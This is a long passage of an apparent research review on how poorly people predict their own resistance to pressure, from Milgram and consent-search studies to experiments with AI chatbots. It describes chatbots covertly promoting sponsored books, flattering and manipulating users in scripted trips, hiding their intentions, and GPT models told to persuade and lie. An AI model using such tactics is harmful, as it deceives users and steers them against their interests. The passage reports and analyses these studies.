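*Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (Mazzocco, Reitler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people make better predictions once they know the results of Milgram's 1963 experiment. Online, 414 adults read an account of the experiment, imagined being the teacher, and predicted where they and "the average person" would stop giving shocks. Half of them first learned that 65% of the real participants had continued to the highest shock.

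According to ScienceBlog's *Most People Think They'd Resist Authority*, people expected to stop at around level 7 of 30 and thought the average person would stop at around level 12. Those levels are 105 and 180 volts on Milgram's shock machine. The real participants reached level 27 on average, so people's forecasts were about 20 levels too low for themselves and 15 too low for others.

Learning the true rate changed people's predictions about others but not about themselves. About a third of the participants had already heard of Milgram's experiments, and they were no more realistic about their own behaviour than the rest.

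The men who refused in the 1963 study all reached level 20 first, so believing that one would have been among them is no reason to predict stopping at level 7. The belief itself may be reasonable, because 35% of the participants did eventually refuse, and a person knows things about herself that are not reflected in the 65% who never refused.

The informed group may not have adjusted its predictions for others enough, either. If 65% of people press switch 30, the average stopping point is at least 0.65 × 30 = 19.5, even if everyone else refuses to press the first switch. If the average of 12 covers both halves of the sample equally, the informed half could have averaged 19.5 only if the uninformed half averaged about 4.5, which is lower than people predicted for themselves.

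The study's wording probably made refusal look easier than it was. *Basic Instructions for Participants*, the supplement that contains the scenario, states that the experimenter will end the study if the reader refuses a fourth time. Milgram's participants did not know how many times they would have to refuse, or whether refusing would work. Readers are also told that they begin to feel uncomfortable, and then have to say at what level, if any, they would "disobey and end the study". This wording presents the situation as a test of disobedience, but the men in 1963 thought they were helping with a memory experiment.

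The Polish experiment with a robot and a professor gives some reason to doubt that people today are less obedient than people in 1963. In that experiment, 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons, going past the level where the average American forecaster expected to stop.

### Comparing forecasters with people who face the request

The forecasts in the Ohio State study and the behaviour they concern are sixty years apart. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) offers a fairer comparison because its forecasters and participants came from the same population at about the same time.

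One study tested 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described a sensory deprivation experiment in which six people in Rome had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, he said, but he had carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data. He wanted to repeat the experiment with students, and asked each participant to write a statement persuading the friends they had just named to join. The statement had to be enthusiastic and could not mention the negative effects.

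The experimenter left the student alone for three minutes to think, and then for another seven in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms from a research committee. Students could refuse without penalty, and any who thought the experiment was unethical could report it anonymously by putting a form in the mailbox.

Of the 149 students, 76.5% wrote the statement and reported nothing, 14.1% refused to write it, and 9.4% reported the experimenter. Another 138 students read a detailed description of the situation and said what they would do. Only 3.6% thought they would obey, while 31.9% thought they would refuse and 64.5% thought they would report him.

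Nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had also written the statement. If resisting means not doing what the persuader wants, only 26 of the 149 students (17%) resisted. Friends of the other 123, including those nine, would have received a misleading invitation, although a report might have led the committee to stop the experiment.

The forecasters read that reporting was an option, while participants had to notice the forms and work out what they could do with them. According to Bocchiaro and colleagues, students who refused to write often took little interest in their surroundings afterwards and seem not to have examined the mailbox or the forms. This may explain much of the gap between predicted and actual reporting, but it explains less well why so few refused, since everybody knows they can say no.

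The other set of experiments tested a request that threatened the participant's own interests. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) wanted to know whether judges can tell how free people feel when the police ask to search them. In a laboratory, a student experimenter in ordinary clothes asked university students to unlock their phones and hand them over. The only explanation was that the experimenter would need to take the phone out of the room "to check for some things".

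Students were randomly assigned either to face the request or to imagine it and make a forecast. Both groups sat in the same laboratory, met the same experimenter and read the same words. In a second study, some participants were also told that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment.

| Request | People asked | Forecasters | Said they would comply | Complied |
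|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a misleading invitation to friends | 149 | 138 | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Hand over an unlocked phone, first study | 103 | 100 | 27.6% | 97.1% |
| Hand over an unlocked phone, second study | 52 | 49 | 12.2% | 90.4% |
| The same, with a reminder of the right to refuse | 53 | 46 | 30.4% | 83.0% |

In the first study, 56 of the 103 people handed over their phones without hesitating, and only three refused. In the second study, 81% of those who received the reminder understood that they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of those who did not. But the reminder lowered compliance by only 7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

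The gap between predicted and actual compliance also appears with other requests. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), 27% of forecasters said they would let an experimenter read their web search history, but 92% of those actually asked agreed. Further experiments in the paper found a gap for requests to search people's bags and in a more representative sample of the public.

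Sommers and Bohns acknowledge that participants may have handed over their phones because they assumed an ethics board would not allow anything terrible to happen. If so, complying was fairly sensible, and the forecasters' mistake was to overlook how much people trust a university laboratory.

### Underrating oneself and overrating others

Participants in the Ohio State study expected others to give way sooner than they would themselves. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described a similar pattern in how people view the mass media. He called it the third-person effect, the tendency to think that messages influence other people more than oneself. His first example was from the Second World War, when Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers with white officers, urging the soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. The officers responded by withdrawing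 the unit the next day, although Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had affected the soldiers.

The third-person effect could arise because people underrate a message's influence on themselves or because they overrate its influence on others, as the officers perhaps did. The first mistake could lead someone to accept a job as gatekeeper without taking precautions, and the second could lead to unnecessary restrictions.

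In *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories* (2008), Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton asked one group of students to rate how much they and their classmates agreed with various statements about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. A second group read conspiracy theories about her death before giving the same ratings. This group also estimated how much they and their classmates had agreed with the statements before reading the theories.

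The ratings of students who read nothing show roughly where the students who read the theories must have started. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first group averages 3 on a seven-point scale and the second averages 4. The theories have then moved the readers by about 1 point. If the readers say they were already at 3.8, they admit to a change of only 0.2 and so underrate the influence on themselves. If they say their classmates moved from 3 to 4, they are right about others. In the real results, students likewise estimated the change in their classmates accurately but underestimated the change in themselves.

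In that study, the third-person effect came entirely from people's mistakes about themselves. In the obedience and consent studies, forecasters underestimated the influence on other people as well as on themselves. The Amsterdam forecasters predicted that 18.8% of students at their university would obey, but 76.5% did. Their prediction for other students was 58 percentage points too low, compared with 73 points too low for themselves.

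One reason for the difference may be that most people have seen others come to believe dubious claims, so students can judge how far their classmates will believe a rumour. Few people have seen anyone asked to hand over an unlocked phone or recruit friends for a dangerous experiment. Douglas and Sutton's students had also just read the material they were judging, while the forecasters in the other studies had to imagine the pressure.

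### Believing oneself better than average

Most people think they are more moral than most others. Bocchiaro and colleagues largely use this belief to explain why 96.4% of forecasters said they would disobey or report the experimenter. The figures support a smaller role for it, because most of these forecasters thought others would refuse too and so were not claiming to be better than them.

People's belief that they are better than average explains only the difference between their forecasts for themselves and for others. In Amsterdam, that difference was 15 percentage points (18.8 − 3.6), about a fifth of the total error of 73 points. In the Ohio State study, it was 5 levels out of an error of about 20. The rest of the error comes from misjudging how people in general behave.

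The phone studies are less consistent. In the first, forecasters thought they were more likely than "a reasonable person" to hand over their phones (27.6% versus 14.1%). In the second, without the reminder, they thought they were less likely to (12.2% versus 26.5%). Some forecasters may have taken "a reasonable person" to mean a sensible person rather than a typical one.

Bocchiaro and colleagues also suggest that people first decide what they would do and then assume that others would do much the same, which psychologists call false consensus. This would explain why forecasts for others are too low even when forecasters have no wish to flatter others. It also fits the Ohio State result, because people who learn how others behaved would no longer need to guess from what they would do themselves, so they would correct their forecasts for others but not for themselves.

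### Failing to imagine what refusing costs

Forecasters seem to overlook how unpleasant it is for anyone to say no. Sommers and Bohns argue that refusing a direct request implies that the person asking is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper, and people will go to great lengths to avoid that. Someone who only reads about the request doesn't feel this embarrassment, so refusing seems easy.

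People who faced the request in the first phone study rated refusing as harder than forecasters expected. On a seven-point scale that combined how easy, comfortable and free it felt to refuse, they averaged 3.3, while forecasters predicted 4.1. In the second study, people who faced the request and people who imagined it had much the same beliefs about whether refusing would cost them their payment, so fear of losing the money does not explain the gap.

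The difference of about 0.8 points on the freedom scale is much smaller than the difference in compliance. This could mean that a little pressure is enough to make most people comply, or that the scale measures pressure poorly. People who have just complied may also exaggerate the pressure to excuse themselves.

Sommers and Bohns consider two other explanations for the high compliance. Participants may have been deferring to the experimenter's authority, though an undergraduate in everyday clothes has little authority. They may also have complied without thinking. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people let someone jump the queue for a photocopier as readily when he said he had "to make copies" as when he said he was in a rush. The reason given to Sommers and Bohns's participants, "to check for some things", was similarly empty. Thoughtlessness explains the Amsterdam results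 less well, because those students had ten minutes alone to think, and many spent the time composing a misleading statement.

If embarrassment is the main obstacle to refusing, people should find it easier to refuse in writing. Sommers and Bohns report that people comply less with requests made by flyer or email than with requests made in person. In one of the studies they cite, Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns's *Ask in Person* (2017), participants asked strangers to fill in a survey and predicted how many would agree. They underestimated the number when asking face to face and overestimated it when asking by email.

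The largest gaps between forecasts and behaviour come from face-to-face requests, and they may not carry over to text-only persuasion, because the forecasting error can disappear or reverse in writing. But a gatekeeper who has to keep reading and replying cannot ignore the other side as easily as a stranger can ignore an email asking for a favour. A long conversation could also bring back some of the embarrassment of refusing, since people often treat a chatbot politely. The email study does not test either possibility, and the predictions came from the people making the requests, not from those deciding whether to agree.

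### Not knowing why one did something

People may not learn from experience that they give in easily. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson offered one possible reason in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, and explain them afterwards with whatever cause seems plausible.

In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

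A person who explains past choices this way will remember few occasions on which pressure changed their mind. They remember agreeing to work at the weekend because the project was interesting, and buying the extended warranty because it was good value. When asked whether they would give in to pressure, they can recall little evidence that they would. The same failure would explain why Douglas and Sutton's students thought they had always believed what they had only just read.

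The stockings study is an extreme case because hardly anyone would think of an item's position as a reason to choose it. Social pressure is easier to notice, and some of the Amsterdam students named it. One said "It was expected of me, that's why I continued", and another reported cooperating because the experimenter asked. These students may have felt the pressure and reported it, or they may have chosen the most respectable excuse. Given Nisbett and Wilson's argument, it is hard to tell which, and the freedom ratings should be treated with caution too.

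Experience changes people's judgement of what is reasonable. In the second phone study, without the reminder, 83% of those who had faced the request said a reasonable person would hand over their phone, compared with 27% of forecasters. They may have learned something from a few seconds under pressure that forecasters could not imagine, or they may have been defending what they had just done.

### Cheap answers

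All these explanations assume that forecasters say what they really expect, but they may have less interesting reasons for predicting that they would refuse. Forecasters risk nothing by giving the admirable answer, and some may take "What would you do?" to mean "What would be right?". Written descriptions also leave out everything except the troubling request, so forecasters give it all their attention. If that is what happens, a forecast is a statement of values, and calling it overconfident would be a mistake.

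The form of the question can also exaggerate the gap. The phone and Amsterdam studies asked people to pick an option, not to state a chance. Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of refusing will say that she would refuse. If a hundred people like her answered, the forecast would be that nobody complies, even though by their own estimates about 40 would.

If forecasters answered sincerely, this could explain only part of the gap. Those who said they would not comply must have put their chance of complying at 50% at most, while those who said they would comply may have been certain. The highest average forecast that fits the answers is therefore 27.6% + (72.4% ÷ 2), or about 64%, in the first phone study, where 97% complied. In the Amsterdam study it is about 52%, and 77% complied. Even on the most generous reading, forecasters underestimated their compliance by 25 to 33 percentage points.

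Researchers can pay for accuracy to discourage insincere answers. Sommers and Bohns told 99 people online that the Los Angeles police had asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and offered a $1 bonus to anyone who could guess within three how many had agreed. The average guess was 65% and the median was 80%. All but three drivers had agreed. Eight people won the bonus. Sommers and Bohns again offered money for accurate predictions in their 2024 paper, and the gap between predicted and actual compliance remained.

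These guesses show that people really do underestimate how often others comply, because participants had no reason to give up a dollar bonus to make Los Angeles drivers look good. The guesses are weaker evidence about people's predictions of their own behaviour, which vanity is more likely to distort. The bonus was also small and hard to win, so some people may not have put in much effort.

People may predict their behaviour better when they have more at stake and know exactly what they will have to refuse. The two AI-box gatekeepers who gave their opponent a 2% chance or less of winning had money at stake, and both held out. Two games are very little evidence, but one difference from the laboratory studies may matter. The gatekeepers knew beforehand that someone would try to make them say yes, whereas the students who handed over their phones had come to take part in a study, and the request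 was over before most of them saw it as a decision.

The people who made the forecasts in these studies were not the people who faced the requests. The studies can therefore measure the average gap between prediction and behaviour, but not whether the people most sure they would resist are the most likely to do so. One finding from the Ohio State study suggests they may not be. According to ScienceBlog, conscientious people predicted that they would obey less than others, but in earlier replications of Milgram's experiment, conscientious people had obeyed more.

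## What people know of an AI's influence on them

Milgram asked people to predict what they would do under pressure, whereas researchers studying AI persuaders have mostly asked people afterwards how the AI influenced them. People's predictions, their awareness during the conversation and their later reports can all differ. For example, someone might correctly predict that flattery will work on her, fail to notice it during the conversation, and later remember the conversation as neutral.

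### Advice on the trolley problem

In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*) gave Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger into its path. Most people favour using the switch but not pushing the stranger.

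Before judging, each participant read an answer from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had given opposite answers when the researchers reworded the question, which let them use three real answers in favour and three against. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from a chatbot and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

The advice had a large effect on judgements about the bridge dilemma. When participants knew it came from ChatGPT, 63% of those advised to push the stranger thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those advised not to. When the advice was attributed to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice also changed judgements about the switch dilemma.

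Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said yes. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, a science news item, describes this as 80% saying the advice had not influenced them. But the question covered only whether their judgement would have been the same, so a participant could truthfully answer yes even if the advice had made them surer of it.

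The 80% figure is consistent with people being right about themselves. Across the whole experiment, 20% said their judgement would have been different without ChatGPT's advice. The 38-point gap between the two ChatGPT groups in the bridge version could arise if an average of 19% of people in each group had changed their judgement.

Krügel and colleagues asked people how they would have judged without the advice, and the answers show that people underestimated its influence. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have judged much alike without it. If people could discount the advice, their answers should also have been alike. But people who had read advice in favour of the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have favoured it anyway, in both versions and with both sources.

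Suppose that 44 in every 100 people would approve of pushing the stranger without any advice, and that advice raises this to 63 in one group and lowers it to 25 in the other. If everyone knew how the advice had affected them, 19 in every 100 people in each group would say that it had changed their judgement, and their answers would put approval without advice at 44 in both groups. If only five in every 100 say so, the answers put it at 58 in one group and 30 in the other. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, a real difference of 28 points is very unlikely, so many of them must be mistaken about whether the advice changed their judgement.

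### Other explanations for the result

Participants read the advice before making any judgment, so they had no earlier answer to remember. They had to guess what they would have thought without it, and the most natural guess was what they thought now. They still misjudged the advice's influence, but they might not have if they had written down their view beforehand. Some may also have known that the advice had swayed them but not wanted to admit it.

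A more serious problem is that Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants. The rest had failed to identify either their advisor or the advice when asked at the end. Someone who skimmed the advice and later assumed that it agreed with her would pass this check only if it did agree. The remaining participants would then tend to agree with their advice even if it had persuaded none of them, and they would be right to say that they would have made the same judgement anyway. Analysing all 1,851 participants would help show how much of the result this explains.

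The study is also one of the few to compare how people judge an AI's influence on themselves and on others. While 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice, only 67% thought the other participants would have. This fits the third-person effect, although the question covered advice from the "moral advisor" as well as from ChatGPT. 79% also said they were more ethical than the other participants.

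### Advice without reasons

People who follow advice often say the argument convinced them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether the argument mattered. The experiment, run in May 2023, used the bridge version again, with 1,269 people who had passed the same kind of check. Half the versions of the advice kept ChatGPT's reasons, and the other half gave only its recommendation.

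| Advice | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Removing the reasons from the advice made no reliable difference, even though participants rated advice with reasons as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a moral dilemma unpleasant, welcome any way out of it, and justify taking it afterwards. They cite as evidence that people who followed the advice rated the same text as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, for advice with reasons). Krügel and colleagues explain that these people couldn't credit a chatbot with moral authority, so they credited its argument instead.

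Another possible explanation for the ratings is that the people who followed ChatGPT despite doubting its authority were the ones who already found its argument good. The difference between the two sources was much smaller among all participants, including those who rejected the advice (3.95 against 3.76), but that would fit either explanation.

The comparison with and without reasons is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the reasons at random. It suggests that people may be wrong to expect to be safe from an AI unless it produces a good argument. But a trolley problem is unusual, since it has no agreed answer and nobody has to act on the judgement. In the political experiments described earlier, giving people facts did change their opinions.

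### Reports after a conversation

Later studies replaced the single piece of advice with conversations and used more realistic choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

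When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it tried to persuade them. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade later reported noticing any bias. Persuasion therefore changed the choices of at least 34 in every 100 people. Even if those 34 include all 22 who reported noticing bias, at least 12 changed their choice without reporting any bias.

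People who noticed the chatbot's bias usually knew what it was promoting, and 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbot to hide its intentions, only 14.6% of people noticed bias, but the chatbot was also less persuasive, with the share choosing a sponsored book falling to 40.7%.

Knowing about the promotion did not reliably protect people either. Salvi and colleagues warned another group in advance and labelled the sponsored books, and 55.5% still chose one. Choosing one may have been reasonable, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and a promoted book could be as good as any other. The result is therefore weaker evidence about requests that a person has a reason to refuse.

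*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) studied AI writing assistants that favoured one side of an issue. About 34% of people whose assistant shared their view thought it had affected their argument, compared with about 20% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. The first group also accepted more of the assistant's suggestions, so they had more influence to report.

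### Liking a chatbot and noticing its influence

Some claims that people are unaware of an AI's influence rest on indirect evidence. In the Hong Kong study of moral judgements, Teng and colleagues asked the 53 participants how likeable and convincing they found each chatbot. Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots similarly, and Teng and colleagues concluded that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them.

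The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed that the chatbot was arguing for something. A person can notice this and still like the chatbot just as much. With 53 participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

An experiment on investment advice shows why such ratings measure awareness poorly. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people with stock-market experience ranked three real but unnamed drug companies as investments. They then talked to an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the companies again. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values.

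Tailoring the AI's arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Rahman and colleagues also asked people how much the AI had affected their decision, and tailoring raised the average answer from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. It made no detectable difference to how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy people found the AI, or to how correct they thought its advice was, so those ratings alone might have suggested that people had missed the influence.

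People's reports of how much an AI had influenced them also tended to follow the real effects in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 304 people rated a series of factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI's response to each, and rated them again. After each one, they rated how much the AI had influenced them, on the same scale.

| | Average move towards the AI's side | Average influence reported |
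|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hesitant wording | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Neutral wording | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Very confident wording | 13.2 | 61.9 |

The two columns measure different things, so the larger numbers on the right do not mean that people exaggerated the influence. More importantly, the columns rise and fall together, with one exception. People felt nearly as influenced by very confident wording as by neutral wording, but only neutral wording made them reliably more likely to switch sides than hesitant wording did.

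These averages do not show that any one person can tell how far an AI has moved them. The question was also easy to answer, because Wu and colleagues showed participants their first rating on the scale while they gave the second. Rahman and colleagues likewise had people commit to a ranking before the conversation and showed it beside the AI's. Participants in the trolley and book experiments had no earlier answer to compare with. This difference may explain why people in some studies recognised an AI's influence and people in others missed it, but testing this would require an experiment that randomly gave some people a record of their earlier view.

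A record of opinions might still miss effects on behaviour. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the kinds of conversation from which people said they learned most changed opinions more than other kinds did, but did not produce more signatures. People who judge an AI's influence by whether they learned something that changed their minds may overlook its effect on what they did.

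### Noticing manipulation as it happens

People may forget what they noticed during a conversation by the time they report on it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave 150 people a button to flag manipulative messages while they used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten manipulative moments, each followed by a choice. In one, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. In another, it suggested putting client names and internal messages into the presentation.

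Four in five participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. Flattery was especially hard to notice, or seemed especially harmless. People flagged 4% of the flattering messages and accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human memories or sensations, but still accepted 73% of the suggestions. The study had no comparison group with an honest chatbot, so the acceptance rates include suggestions that people would have accepted anyway.

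People who didn't press the button to report manipulation may still have noticed it. In two of the groups, a cartoon dog on the screen barked when software detected manipulation, and a message named the suspected tactic. People in these groups also rarely pressed the button, even though they had just read a warning. They may have disagreed with the warning, or seen no point in reporting what the software had already detected.

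In one of these groups, people could dismiss the warning without replying. They went along with 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% among people who received no warnings, but they did not flag reliably more messages. So people can resist more without showing reliably more awareness on the researchers' measure, and readers in the book experiment could know about the promotion and still choose a promoted book.

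### The lack of forecasts

There seems to be no published study in which people forecast their own resistance and an AI then tries to get the same people to do something harmful. The gatekeepers in the AI-box experiments made forecasts first, but they then faced a human persuader.

The nearest evidence about AI comes from three experiments in which Jones and colleagues had students rate themselves on a general questionnaire designed to measure how easily people are persuaded. Within each experiment, the scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to how often the AI persuaded them. Only the part of the questionnaire about people's inclination to think hard held up statistically. Students who scored one standard deviation above average on that part were persuaded about 4 percentage points less often.

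Knowing physics, logic or probability did not make students harder to persuade in that subject, so someone who expects to resist because she knows the field may be relying on knowledge that won't protect her. But a questionnaire about general character can't show whether people are overconfident, because people don't estimate their chance of giving in to a particular request when they answer it.

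### The missing experiment

A direct test needs a harmful action mild enough for an ethics committee to allow. Participants could take a short paid job guarding another participant's £2 bonus, and agree not to release it to anyone without a code. Releasing it to someone without the code would break a duty they had accepted and cost a stranger money, which the researchers could repay afterwards.

Before starting, each participant would estimate their chance of keeping the rule with an AI trying to get the bonus, with a human trying to get it, and with a partner who only wanted to chat. Participants could not revise their forecasts, and would earn more for accurate ones. The researchers would then assign partners at random. The AI and human persuaders would have the same goal and the same amount of time, and the neutral chats would show how many people release the money when nobody asks them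 to. The main outcome would be whether participants released the bonus, not what they said about it.

One way to reward accuracy is to pay each forecaster £2 × (1 − e²), where e² is the forecast's squared error, as in the Brier score. Forecasters then maximise their expected payment by giving the probability they believe. For example, someone with a 70% chance of resisting the AI has an expected squared error of 0.21 if she forecasts 70%, but 0.30 if she forecasts 100%.

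Paying people for accurate forecasts about themselves gives them a reason to make those forecasts come true. Someone who forecast a 90% chance of resisting would earn £1.98 by resisting and 38p by giving in, so she would have an extra £1.60 incentive to resist. Paying people only for forecasts about others would avoid this, but people may judge others differently from themselves.

Even an unpaid forecast could change behaviour, because asking people whether they can resist an AI warns them that one may try to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning reduced persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the same for a statement of the chatbot's intent, although about a fifth of the people who received the statement could not correctly recall it afterwards. The warning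 and labels in the book experiment had no reliable effect, so it is hard to guess how much a forecast would change behaviour.

Half of the participants should therefore make no forecast. Suppose 70% of the people who make a forecast resist the AI, but only 60% of the others do. Forecasts averaging 70% would look perfectly calibrated, but would overstate how many people resist when they haven't been asked for a forecast. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would take about 360 people in each group. Testing three kinds of partner, each with and without a forecast, would take six groups and a little over 2,100 people, about as many as in the book experiment.

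The same participants could supply the other two measures. A randomly chosen part of each group could have a button for flagging attempts at influence, since giving it to everyone might put them all on guard. Afterwards, everyone could say whether they would have kept the rule in an ordinary chat. The neutral groups would show how often people actually do, and researchers could check the answers against that rate, much as the trolley experiment did.

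If people gave themselves a 90% chance of resisting either an AI or a human persuader, and 70% resisted each, they would be overconfident by 20 points, but the error would not be specific to AI. If instead 88% resisted the human and 70% the AI, they would be misjudging AI in particular. Researchers could also check whether the people who gave themselves the highest chances were the ones who resisted, which the studies of obedience and consent could not do.

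## What makes people resist more or less

How well people resist an AI depends more on what they know about it, and on whether they find out when it is wrong, than on their character. The most detailed evidence comes from four experiments in which Jones and colleagues varied how reliable an assistant had been before it tried to change someone's mind. Other researchers have tested protections such as labels, training and a second AI that watches the conversation. Some of these work, but those that make people reject bad advice can also make them reject good advice.

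### Learning from an assistant's record

Students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, taking up to five minutes on each, and answered those five again.

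In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. They used GPT-4.5 (February 2025, no longer available) in the first three experiments and GPT-5 (August 2025) in the fourth.

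Persuader success in the table is the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. People given feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
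| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The 67% and 21% in the paper's abstract for the effect of feedback come from Experiment 3 alone. The abstract's figures of 83% for AI and 65% for human advisers cover all five conversations in Experiment 4, so they are not in the table.

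In Experiment 1, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. The 123 students had learned something from the feedback, since they followed the always-right assistant more often than the never-right one. But 61% still followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, while about 40% would have switched answers by chance. They had noticed its record, and rated its reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

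When a question has two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can choose the answer the adviser argues against. Some students seem to have started doing this. When the never-right assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Its success rate rose again in the fifth, probably because students were less sure of their own answer.

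A good record made the assistant more dangerous if it then misled someone. In Experiment 1, the assistant that had always been right until then argued for a false answer in its last conversation with 24 of the students, and persuaded 96% of them.

### Without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but never told them the correct answers. The assistant's record then made no difference to the fifth conversation. The assistant succeeded with 89% of students when it had been wrong every time before, and with 90% when it had been right every time.

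Students noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations, about questions they felt sure of, the never-right assistant persuaded them in 53% of disagreements and the always-right one in 83%. Afterwards, they also said the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes. But rejecting some of the never-right assistant's claims did not make them more suspicious of its next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

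The two experiments took place at different times, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About 3% of students would have switched answers by chance.

Feedback lowered the success of the never-right assistant from 48% to 21%. It also raised the success of the always-right assistant from 38% to 67%, even though that assistant was now arguing for something false. With around 50 students in each group, either change could plausibly be nearly 20 points larger or smaller. Feedback protects people from an adviser that consistently gives bad advice, but it could leave them more exposed to one that gives good advice until it has something to gain.

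Some students in Experiment 3 received only a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but feedback changed the influence of both in much the same way. This suggests that students were learning how far to rely on a source, whether it conversed with them or only gave a hint, and that conversation itself made the source more persuasive.

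### Human advisers

Experiment 4 involved 263 American adults who received feedback and talked to either GPT-5 or another participant. The human advisers had taken the same quiz and had to argue for an assigned answer. The AI did much better with a perfect record than with a mixed one (90% against 55%), while the human advisers did only slightly better (51% against 45%).

Human advisers may have failed to benefit from being right because they explained the correct answers badly. Even when they argued for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One told their partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile high.

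In the first conversation, before it had any track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 50% for the human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. That may be slightly too strong, because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. In a fairer comparison, its success rose from 74% at the start to 90% after a perfect record, though this increase was only just statistically reliable.

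People in all four experiments had little reason to try hard, since they received no money for correct answers and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The instructions also called the persuader an "advisor", which may have encouraged people to rely on it. However, GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up. Across the experiments, the AI abandoned its position in 11% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer and the person initially disagreed. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then removed the two questions that caused the most trouble. Some of the apparent resistance to GPT-4.5 may therefore have been due to the model giving up.

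### Who holds out

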